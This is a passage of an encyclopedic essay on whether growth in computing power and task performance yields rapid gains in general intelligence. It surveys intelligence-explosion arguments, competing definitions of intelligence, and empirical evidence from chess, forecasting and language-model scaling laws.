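# Whether more computing power and better task performance bring rapid gains in general intelligence

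## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Since the 1960s, computer scientists, philosophers and economists have disagreed about how quickly machines could match and then pass human intelligence. Intelligence here means average ability across many mental tasks, a definition the economist Robin Hanson uses. One influential argument holds that machines with more processing power do such tasks better and that the processing power behind artificial intelligence (AI) is growing very fast, so the general intelligence of machines could grow very fast too.

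That summary hides a step. A machine can get better at a fixed set of tasks without getting better at anything else, and something has to connect the one kind of improvement with the other. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence is ability at mental tasks, so a system that gets better at tasks gets more intelligent.
2. More processing power makes systems better at tasks.
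3. The improvement is broad, and reaches well beyond the tasks in a system's training.
4. Effective processing power (raw computing power multiplied by the efficiency that better algorithms and data add) grows fast enough to make the improvement rapid, perhaps because AI helps to produce more of it.

If all four premises hold, the general intelligence of AI systems could rise rapidly. Supporters often add that forecasters can predict the size of the gain from the inputs. The argument does not depend on this, since progress could be rapid but erratic, or slow but regular.

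### From brain estimates to language models

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, is the best-known early account of runaway machine intelligence. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on the machine's skill at design, not on faster chips. Good also expected the first such machine to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry", a guess that the success of neural networks has since made more plausible.

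The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), distinguishes this argument from one about processing speed. In a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985, human-level AI designs faster processors, runs on them, and so finishes the next design sooner. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Physical limits would stop the process long before speed became infinite. The final machines would be faster than the first but not necessarily more intelligent, and Chalmers does not count speed alone as intelligence. If intelligence is defined by task performance, speed contributes to it, because many tasks have deadlines.

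In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec claimed that AI performance tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. To estimate how fast a machine would have to be to match the brain, he compared the edge and motion detectors in the human retina with computer vision programs that did a similar job. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, his summary of a book chapter from the same year, estimates that matching the retina takes about 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) and that the brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina. Matching the brain would therefore take perhaps 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second. He expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s.

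*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) lists Moravec's earlier estimates. In 1974 he put the brain at about 10^12 operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that in ten years. By the mid-1980s his estimate was 10^13, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s it became 10^14, in a $1,000 computer, by about 2030. A hundredfold rise in 25 years gives little reason for confidence in the estimate. But if computing power grows exponentially, an error of that size changes the predicted date fairly little, because a hundredfold increase takes fewer than seven doublings.

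The inventor Ray Kurzweil relied on the same tolerance in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. Even so, he expected that much computing to be available for $1,000 by 2023. But he called hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and he found scanning the brain and copying its design the most compelling way to get the missing software.

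In late 2008 Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the subject in a long series of blog posts, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves its own abilities very quickly. Yudkowsky thought it likely, but for reasons closer to Good's than to Kurzweil's. He argued that people invented science and writing without redesigning their own brains, whereas an AI could redesign itself. He objected to forecasters who treated graphs of Moore's Law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) as the fundamental reality. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these ideas in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He expressed the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement.

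Since 2020 the argument has rested mostly on language models, the kind of AI behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. That year, OpenAI researchers reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as the model, its data and the computing power used to train it grow. Moravec and Kurzweil had to compare computers with brains, whereas their successors could train a series of models, each with more computing power than the last, and measure how much the extra power improved them.

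### How a language model uses computing power

A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, developers feed the network a very large amount of text. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly so that the model would give a higher probability to the one that actually came next.

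Loss measures how bad these predictions are. It is usually the average of −ln p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it a probability of one quarter has a loss of 1.39. A loss of zero would require predicting every piece with certainty, and human writing is not that predictable.

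Compute means the amount of calculation, which researchers usually count in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. People also use the word loosely for the speed of a processor or for the chips themselves. Moravec's and Kurzweil's figures for the brain are speeds, whereas training compute is a total. For example, a machine that performs 10^14 operations per second performs about 10^21 in four months. Pre-training now uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

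After pre-training, developers refine the model for particular uses in a stage called post-training. One important method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check the answer and award the score.

Inference is the use of a finished model, and inference compute is the computation each use requires. Inference compute matters much more than it once did because developers now train some models, called reasoning models, to work through long intermediate steps before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave a long justification. A reasoning model checked a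 pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and correctly answered "coffee bean".

For most of the past decade, AI improved largely through bigger training runs. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since the start of 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used (inference compute). "More processing power" in the second premise therefore covers both training compute and inference compute. A developer pays for training compute once and every user benefits, whereas someone has to pay for inference compute again with every question. Extra inference compute can raise a model's score without changing its weights.

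Because a lower loss does not show which tasks a model has become better at, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or a benchmark score to compute, model size or data. Broader measures include the Epoch Capabilities Index and the time horizon. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one number per model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it is predicted to complete at a stated success rate.

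### Logarithms, and what "predictable" means

Most charts in this field have at least one logarithmic axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiplications (10, 100, 1,000) rather than equal additions (10, 20, 30). A quantity that doubles every year curves steeply upwards on an ordinary chart but makes a straight line when the vertical axis is logarithmic, so even a straight line there means very fast growth. When Kurzweil plotted 49 twentieth-century calculating machines this way, the line bent upwards, which meant that the doubling time was shrinking. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

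The logarithm has a less cheerful side. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, put the modern form of the claim in one line of *Three Observations* (2025): the intelligence of a model roughly equals the logarithm of the resources that go into training and running it. He called the gains "continuous and predictable". Suppose he is right, and write I = k log R, with I for intelligence, R for resources and k for a constant. If resources double every d years, then R = R₀ × 2^(t/d) after t years, and

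I = k log R₀ + (k log 2 / d) × t.

Under Altman's formula, exponential growth in resources raises intelligence by the same amount each year, which is a straight line on an ordinary chart. Each increase requires a constant multiple of the resources needed for the one before. Altman's dramatic conclusions come from another of his observations, that the social and economic value of a linear increase in intelligence is "super-exponential". One can accept his formula, and even his confidence in prediction, and still think that he has described steady progress in intelligence and added a bold theory of its value.

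Computer chess gives a feel for the arithmetic. On Moravec's chart, machines rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997, while the number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-million-fold. Ten million is seven factors of ten, so each tenfold increase went with about 270 rating points. (Some of the credit belongs elsewhere, as Moravec says, to a handful of good ideas and to stored openings and endings.)

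Unlike compute, intelligence has no natural units. Chalmers concedes that if the explosion argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore accepts only measures that fit ordinary intuitions about who is far cleverer than whom. This is reasonable, but it means that exponential growth in intelligence can never be measured directly, as exponential growth in compute can.

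### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

People have rejected each of the premises while accepting others. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in many essays that existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He thought the field lacked theory, and a joke that Moravec reports from his student days put the need at two Newtons and three Einsteins. McCarthy accepted that machines could become generally intelligent, but doubted that they needed faster hardware. Chalmers also considered software a bigger bottleneck than hardware and thought hardware trends a poor guide to dates, yet he took the intelligence explosion seriously because Good's argument for it does not depend on the second premise.

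Chess shows how the first two premises can hold without the third. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, got better at a demanding mental task largely through processing power. Moravec estimated that its special-purpose chips matched a 3 million MIPS computer at calculating chess moves, but the part of the machine that could do anything else ran at only 1,000 MIPS. Adding more of the chess chips would have improved its chess.

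Language models are far less narrow than that, so the objection to the third premise has changed. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel grant that AI systems have superhuman abilities in some domains, but deny that these abilities add up to one general quantity. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments, and see no non-arbitrary way to weight all those goals and environments into a single score. On their view, success on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, doesn't justify conclusions about performance on other kinds. The objection is strongest when two systems have very different strengths and weaknesses. It weakens if a new system beats an old one at nearly everything, because almost any choice of weights would then rank the new system higher.

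Chalmers restated the argument without a general quantity, which makes the third premise easier to test. A capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability, may grow explosively. Whether scientific reasoning or wisdom grows with it depends on how closely each correlates with programming ability in the systems people build, and a correlation found in humans may not hold in machines.

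The fourth premise can also fail on its own. Computers became much cheaper between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect. Funding had fallen as fast as prices, and researchers had moved from $10,000,000 supercomputers to $10,000 workstations. Someone in 1960 who accepted the rest of the argument and correctly predicted the price of computing would still have been wrong about AI progress over the next thirty years.

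### Three meanings of "rapid"

The word "rapid" in the conclusion has at least three senses, and people who seem to disagree about the future are sometimes using different ones.

"Rapid" can mean fast by the calendar, but standards vary. Bostrom calls a transition from human-level to far superhuman intelligence fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. Chalmers allows "within decades" as a conservative reading of "soon after", so a twenty-year transition that Bostrom would call slow would still meet Chalmers's standard.

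It can also mean faster than before, so that the rate of growth itself rises. A quantity that doubles every year for twenty years grows a millionfold but does not meet this standard, because its doubling time never changes. In his model of computing, Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power. If W is knowledge, then dW/dt = cW, so this feedback alone gives ordinary exponential growth with a fixed doubling time. The doubling time shrinks only when he adds spending, N, which grows exponentially and independently, so that dW/dt = cNW.

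In the last sense, "rapid" means faster than others can match, so only a project's speed relative to the rest of the field matters. If every developer doubles its abilities each month, nobody pulls ahead. Even at ordinary speeds, though, a project that improves by 20% a year while the rest of the world improves by 10% doubles its relative advantage in about eight years. By Yudkowsky's account in the 2008 debate, Hanson's extrapolation from past economic transitions pointed to a world economy that doubled every month. But Hanson rejected the idea of a local explosion, in which one project's AI quickly outgrows the abilities of the rest of the world.

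## Intelligence as performance on tasks

The first premise depends on Hanson's definition of intelligence as average ability at mental tasks. In a 2014 blog post about Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, he used this definition to argue against a local intelligence explosion, because if intelligence is only a summary of many skills, there is no single place to improve it.

### Many modules, one average

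Hanson's argument depends on the view that evolution filled the human brain with specialised parts, which he calls modules, and that most mental tasks need many of them at once. He thinks this alone would produce a common factor in people's test scores, even if the modules varied independently. Programmers have spent seventy years building a comparable stock of software modules. Most new modules closely resemble old ones, because software tends to fail outside its intended setting and programmers have to adapt it. A program that does well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules, so doing much better across the same range takes thousands of improvements.

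Hanson worked in AI research for nine years, until the mid-1990s, and never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs for a system make a huge difference. He also thought that a project would have to be much better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning to be much better at learning in general. He compared this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry is coming and that it involves iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop. Industry actually needed thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

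Hanson had made a similar point by parody in June 2011, in a post called "The Betterness Explosion". In the story, someone discovers a general theory of betterness, uses it to get better at health, business, politics and theorising about betterness, and after a few rounds can take over the world. The story is silly because "better" is a label for whatever people want more of, and Hanson suspected that "intelligent" was much the same kind of label. A reader objected that a better cup of tea and a better car have no mechanism in common, whereas the various kinds of intelligent behaviour might. Hanson answered that theories of betterness could exist but were unlikely to add great power. The reader had a point, since having one word for many things is not evidence for or against a shared cause.

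Even if Hanson is right about modules, average performance can rise quickly when the modules share an input. Cheap fertiliser, for example, raised the yields of wheat, rice and potatoes, though the crops have different problems. Processing power might work the same way. Hanson came close to saying so in the same 2014 post, where he wrote that hardware advances seem to drive most innovation in software, because good ideas usually have to wait until computers are cheap enough to run them. His definition is therefore a much stronger argument against one insight making a machine better at everything than against more computing power bringing broad gains.

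Engineering has also moved away from what he described. The developers of a language model train a single network that learns both translation and programming, rather than writing a separate module for each. They now have something close to a single system to improve. Experiments are needed to find out whether improving it improves every skill, because the definition can't settle that.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an Effective Altruism Forum essay, raises a related doubt about how Bostrom uses the word "intelligence". It finds three meanings in his book: ability at most or all of the mental tasks humans can do, a quantity on a single scale, and skill at prediction and planning. Bostrom's argument for self-improvement uses the first two. Like Good's, it starts from a machine that beats humans at every mental task, including designing AI. But to reach exponential growth,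 the argument needs a single quantity that grows at a rate proportional to its current level, and a set of separate abilities doesn't provide one.

A commenter on the essay replied that an AI could improve several variables at once, and the mathematics bears this out. Let x be ability at programming and y ability at designing experiments, and suppose that each speeds up improvement in the other:

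dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx.

If a and b are positive constants, both abilities eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), even though the equations have no variable for intelligence. The lack of such a variable therefore doesn't in itself rule out rapid gains. But this growth depends on each ability helping to improve the other, and a and b could be tiny, or could shrink as the easy improvements run out.

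### How weights decide the ranking

Calculating an average requires choosing weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel criticize this choice. They ask the reader to imagine sorting all mental tasks into types, deciding how much each type matters, and computing one score. One model might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, but there will always be another model, about as plausible, that gives a very different answer.

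A small example with invented scores (out of 100) shows how easily this happens.

| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 90 | 60 | 95 |
| Translating documents | 80 | 60 | 85 |
| Planning deliveries | 40 | 60 | 65 |
| Interpreting photographs | 30 | 50 | 55 |
| Average, equal weights | 60 | 57.5 | 75 |
| Average, weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30% | 55 | 57 | 72 |

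If all four tasks count equally, A is more intelligent than B. If software and translation count for 20% each and the other two tasks for 30% each, B is more intelligent than A, although neither system has changed. If the weights within each pair stay equal, B leads when software and translation together count for less than four-ninths of the total, or about 44%. The concept of intelligence does not determine whether they should count for 40% or 50%.

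System C beats the other two on every task, so it ranks first under any set of positive weights. But the size of its lead depends on the weights. Going from A to C raises the average by 25% with equal weights and by 31% with the other weights. The ranking therefore does not settle the rate of growth, which is what the claim at issue is about. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach the same conclusion about charts of an intelligence explosion, arguing that unless intelligence has a linear ordering, the quantity rising exponentially on the vertical axis cannot be intelligence.

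Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that the tasks belong together. Picking out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, but it has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out of general intelligence would exclude a large part of human thought, but including it would require inventing a way to weigh it against reasoning. Their view also defends AI systems against critics who treat errors no human would make, such as an image classifier mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle, as proof that the machine understands nothing. They compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody counts as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

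### Weighting by simplicity

One response is to look for weights that favour no culture or species. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition that condenses dozens of earlier ones: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula,

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E.

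The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a numerical reward. Chess is one environment, with a reward for winning.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
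- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the result, which Legg and Hutter call universal intelligence.

The weight, 2^(−K(μ)), halves with every extra bit needed to describe the environment. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. A perfect score in the second environment therefore counts about as much as an improvement of 0.001 in the first.

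Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on it. A sensible person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four terms, and it makes the fifth term 58. They argue that since an intelligent agent bets on simple patterns, a measure of intelligence should on average reward such bets. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for defining intelligence. The reasoning certainly has a gap, because preferring simple explanations is a way of guessing which environment one is in, and it doesn't follow that success in simple environments matters more.

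The weights are still somewhat arbitrary, because the length of the shortest program depends on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter concede that choosing a different computer can change which of two agents scores higher. They expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines and simple reference computers, but they had not found an elegant way to remove it.

No program can compute K exactly, so the formula defines intelligence without providing a usable test of it. Legg and Hutter wonder whether a human would score much higher than some machine-learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The more neutral the weights are, the less reason there is to expect a high score to reflect abilities people care about, such as skill in medicine or law.

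### Skill that money can buy

The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that performance is the wrong thing to measure, however the tasks are weighted. Skill at chess is good evidence of general intelligence in people, because they have to learn the game using abilities that would also let them learn many other things. In a machine, it may reflect something else, because developers can give a machine almost any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task, which Chollet calls priors, or by supplying more training data.

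His example is a table that stores game situations together with good responses. For a new situation, it looks up the most similar stored one and gives the same response. With enough stored play, this table could master any video game, yet its ability to generalise is tiny and never increases. OpenAI Five, a system for the team game Dota 2, was close to this example. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100. Within days of the public getting access to it, players well below champion level found reliable ways to beat it.

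Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they could not have prepared for, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. His formal version separates the "intelligent system" from the "skill program" that it produces. In training, the skill program responds to a situation, the task returns a score and feedback, and the system revises itself and produces a new skill program. In evaluation, the final skill program handles new situations without help from the system, and its average result is its skill. The system is more intelligent if it needed less prior knowledge and practice to reach that level of skill, and if the new situations differed more from those in training.

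This definition also uses weights. Chollet attaches a value to each level of skill at each task. He says these values are subjective, and that someone who wants to measure humanlike intelligence should give weight only to tasks that matter to humans. He accepts averaging, as Hanson does, but disagrees with Hanson about what to average.

Chollet's main measure of intelligence takes account of priors and experience, and he discusses computational efficiency separately. Under this definition, compute adds intelligence when it lets a system reach greater skill from the same data, but not when a developer uses it to raise skill by processing more training data. Test scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of research on the ARC puzzles that Chollet designed to test his definition, finds that systems with similar accuracy differ in efficiency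 by a factor of more than a thousand.

In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this may define intelligence too narrowly, so that the benchmark measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. *Continual-ARC* (2026) points out that ARC measures learning only within a single episode. People who use AI agents for days or weeks also need to know whether an agent retains a skill from one job to the next, and whether that skill helps with similar jobs the agent has never met. A system might learn quickly and retain nothing, so even efficiency at acquiring skill can consist of several separate abilities.

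### A chess engine, a lookup table and a slow learner

Three imaginary systems show the differences: a chess engine, a giant table that stores a good response for every situation it will encounter, and a system that learns slowly but already has a lot of knowledge.

| View of intelligence | Chess engine | Giant lookup table | Knowledgeable slow learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson: average over tasks | Low, with one high score among many low ones | High | High |
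| Legg and Hutter: success across environments | Very low | High | Depends on how many environments its knowledge fits |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skill | None to speak of | None to speak of | Low |
| Chilson and Schwitzgebel: no single scale | Strong but narrow | Broad, and very unlike a human | Strong on knowledge, weak on learning |

The definitions agree about the chess engine, because they all require some breadth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation, repeats the best one 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. That program gets a little reward in almost every environment, while Deep Blue does so only at chess.

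The definitions disagree about whether a lookup table can be intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that a machine could pass a test of conversation without any intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how an agent succeeds, as long as it succeeds across a huge range of problems. Chollet attributes the intelligence to whoever worked out the entries, and considers a program that merely encodes the result no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on.

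Nobody could build the table, however, so the dispute matters less in practice. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 sequences of 100 words, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A machine of realistic size that does well in a vast range of unforeseen situations must be using a more compact method than looking up answers. Good performance on enough new tasks is therefore also evidence of generalisation. A high score on a fixed benchmark is much weaker evidence, because a benchmark is small enough for developers to prepare a system for it, deliberately or not.

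The slow learner most resembles a present-day language model, which trains on far more text than any person could read. Hanson's average counts everything the learner can do today. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, slow learning lowers the score because the agent misses rewards while it is learning how an unfamiliar environment works. Chilson and Schwitzgebel use psychologists' distinction between crystallised intelligence (accumulated knowledge and skill) and fluid intelligence (flexible reasoning about new problems), and they see no principled way to weigh one against the other.

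Under Chollet's definition, a language model's intelligence depends on whether the system being judged is the training procedure or the finished model. The training procedure is very inefficient because it starts almost blank and needs an enormous amount of text. The finished model may need only a handful of examples typed in by a user to learn a new task, but only because it starts with so much knowledge from that text. Two people who accept the definition and agree on every test result could therefore still disagree about how intelligent the same model is.

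### Useful averages and economic weights

An average score can be useful even if it doesn't measure a single cause. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which depends on many things, such as lung capacity and muscle, and reduces to none of them. If examiners tested people at running, swimming and sit-ups, the results would correlate, and an overall score would be informative. But a high score wouldn't mean that a person could cope with any possible physical task. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly defends talk of an intelligence explosion in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023). He writes that the arguments need intelligence to exist only in the "normal fuzzy way" in which all concepts exist.

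Defining intelligence as performance on tasks answers the complaint that the word is too vague to use, but it doesn't settle how much a composite score can predict. A fitness score is informative because people who run well also tend to swim well. If AI systems' abilities were not correlated in this way, their average score would still correctly summarize the tests they had taken, but it would do little to predict their performance on the next one.

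The economy may be able to supply the seemingly arbitrary weights, since each task could be weighted by what people pay to have it done. Hanson was already counting by economic value in 2014, when he observed that humans do most of the mental tasks worth doing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would rightly call such weights human-centred. But they also say that general intelligence is always relative to the goals and environments of interest. Someone who asks how AI will affect the economy has already specified the goals of interest, so the weights are arbitrary only in the sense that the choice of question is.

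Weighting tasks by pay is also difficult because prices change with what machines can do. Suppose two kinds of mental work each account for half of all pay, and AI multiplies the output of one by 100 while the other stays the same. With the original weights, output has grown about fiftyfold (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 1 = 50.5). But the abundant work becomes cheap, and if its share of pay falls to 5%, the same change counts as roughly sixfold growth (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95). Statisticians have this problem whenever they measure economic growth during a technological revolution, and they accept it and state which year's prices they use. Weighting by pay also gives almost no weight to tasks that are rare but dangerous, such as designing a new weapon, so weights that suit an economist may mislead someone who studies catastrophic risk.

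### What "growth in intelligence" can mean

By Hanson's definition, intelligence grows when the weighted average rises, whether through thousands of separate improvements or through a shared input. If the scores are percentages, the average can't pass 100, so growth must slow near the top unless testers add harder tasks. A measure of output, such as the value of the work done, has no such limit.

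Output can also grow without any change in the individual worker. In an interview with Richard Hanania, *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson calls any ordinary corporation a superintelligence of sorts, because it is far more capable than any one human, and adds that corporations improve themselves, but not very fast. He is right if intelligence is defined by performance on tasks. Chollet notes that companies, markets and even biological evolution fit widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and he thinks people don't call them intelligent because they are not humanlike enough. But a corporation can get more done by hiring more people of the same ability, and an AI developer can do the same by running more copies of one model. Hanson's usage leaves open whether this makes the whole more intelligent or only adds more of the same intelligence.

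Legg and Hutter's measure cannot grow exponentially for long. No environment yields more than 1 in total reward and the weights add up to no more than 1, so an agent's score, Υ, can't exceed 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always makes the best possible choice given its past observations, has the highest score, but no computer could run it. Growth on this measure means getting closer to AIXI's score. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe adds at most 2^(−1000) to the total, so a machine could master a task that matters enormously to people and barely raise its score.

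For Chollet, intelligence grows when a system needs less practice to reach the same skill. Someone who trains a model on a hundred times as much data and doubles its benchmark score may not have made it any more intelligent. But a new model that matched the old one's scores with a tenth of the training would be a clear advance, provided that its developers had not built in more knowledge to make up the difference.

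Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view allows claims about growth in intelligence only relative to stated goals and environments. One can say that a system writes better software and translates better than last year's. To say that it is 30% more intelligent, one must also state how much weight each goal and environment gets, and the number then reflects those weights as much as the system.

The first premise is therefore true by definition for Hanson, and nearly so for Legg and Hutter if the tasks are varied enough. Chollet would reject it as it stands, because better performance may come from more data or more built-in knowledge. Which definition to use depends on how the conclusion will be used. A company deciding whether to replace its translators has no reason to care how a machine acquired its skill. But a forecast that AI will soon handle problems nobody prepared it for is about learning and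 generalisation, which rising scores on familiar tasks do not establish.

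## How more processing power improves task performance

If intelligence is performance on tasks, researchers can test the second premise by giving a system more computing power and checking whether it does better. Computer scientists were doing this decades before language models existed. More computing power usually improved performance, but each further improvement tended to require several times as much computing power as the one before.

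### Chess, weather and oil wells

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared the performance of computer systems with their computing power in five fields: chess (with records from 1957 to 2019), Go (with records starting in 1990), temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA, a contest in predicting the shapes of proteins, and BP's search for offshore oil. In each field, they fitted a straight line between performance and the logarithm of computing power.

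| Field | Gain from ten times the computing power | Share of variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error smaller by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | 43 percentage points in drilling success | 85% | 33 |

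A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and the number of positions it has to examine multiplies with every turn. If each player has 10 options, looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining 1,000,000. Each extra turn therefore takes ten times the computing power. If each extra turn adds about the same number of rating points, the program's rating rises with the logarithm of computing power. Weather models have a similar problem, since doubling their resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computation.

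Whether 242 rating points is a small gain from a tenfold increase in computing power depends partly on how skill is measured, because chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should win about 80% of the points in a long match, or four for every one that the opponent wins. Each tenfold increase therefore adds the same number of rating points but quadruples the ratio of points won against the same opponent.

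The shares in the table overstate what hardware did alone. Programmers' ideas improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to computing power also includes some of the effect of better ideas. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level, which Deep Blue reached later with vastly more computing power. Their evidence of cause and effect comes mainly from engineers' own experiments. NOAA, for instance, can run a forecast for longer than its schedule allows and see whether the result improves. Such tests show that computing power helps, but the fitted lines give a much less reliable estimate of how much.

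The protein and oil figures are the weakest. Only five protein systems had usable data on computing power. The oil study was meant to cover four companies, but two had too little data and the records of a third looked implausible. The BP estimate also allows for a decline of 14 percentage points a year in the success rate at any fixed level of computing power, as the easy sites ran out.

Overall, a 1% increase in computing power went with an improvement of only 0.02% to 0.11%, depending on the field. Computing power still drove much of the progress because it grew so fast, by 38% a year in chess and 95% a year in Go. Thompson and colleagues therefore concluded that if chips stop getting cheaper, further gains of the same size will cost exponentially more.

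### Which methods benefit

Faster hardware does little for a program that follows fixed rules except help it reach the same answer sooner. In *The Bitter Lesson*, the AI researcher Richard Sutton (2019) argued that during 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computing power had beaten methods that rely on human knowledge. He named two kinds of method that keep improving as computing power grows: search, which examines many possibilities, and learning, which adjusts a system using data or experience.

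Sutton also explained why researchers kept resisting this. Computing power stays roughly constant during a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a system is to build in what experts know. But computing power grows enormously over a longer period, and the built-in knowledge starts to hinder further improvement. In the 1970s, for example, some entrants in a US government speech-recognition competition built in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, and lost to statistical methods that did far more computation. Chess programs based on deep search beat programs based on human strategy. The same happened about 20 years later in Go, where programs also learned by playing against themselves.

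Sutton's examples come from fields where success is easy to score and practice material is plentiful, so they are weaker evidence about tasks without these advantages. They also don't show that computing power is enough. A 2026 essay on Econlib accepts that scale works but argues that human insight is still needed to design and steer the systems that learn. It cites a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which scale raises average quality but surprising errors remain. A reader replied that looking for better general learning methods is what Sutton recommended. That seems right, but it doesn't address Gans's result, because average quality can rise while failures that users can't foresee remain.

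Sutton's lesson therefore supports a narrower version of the second premise, in which more processing power helps systems that search or learn.

### The scaling law for loss

Language models allow a cleaner test than historical records do, because researchers can keep the method fixed and change only the scale. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from the web. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Making it much wider and shallower, with the same number of weights, changed the loss by only a few percent. Scale mattered a great deal, and the loss followed a simple formula:

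L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

- L is the loss.
- C is the training compute, assuming that the developer divides it in the best way between a bigger model and more training.
- C₀ is a fitted constant, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. It depends on how the researchers cut text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
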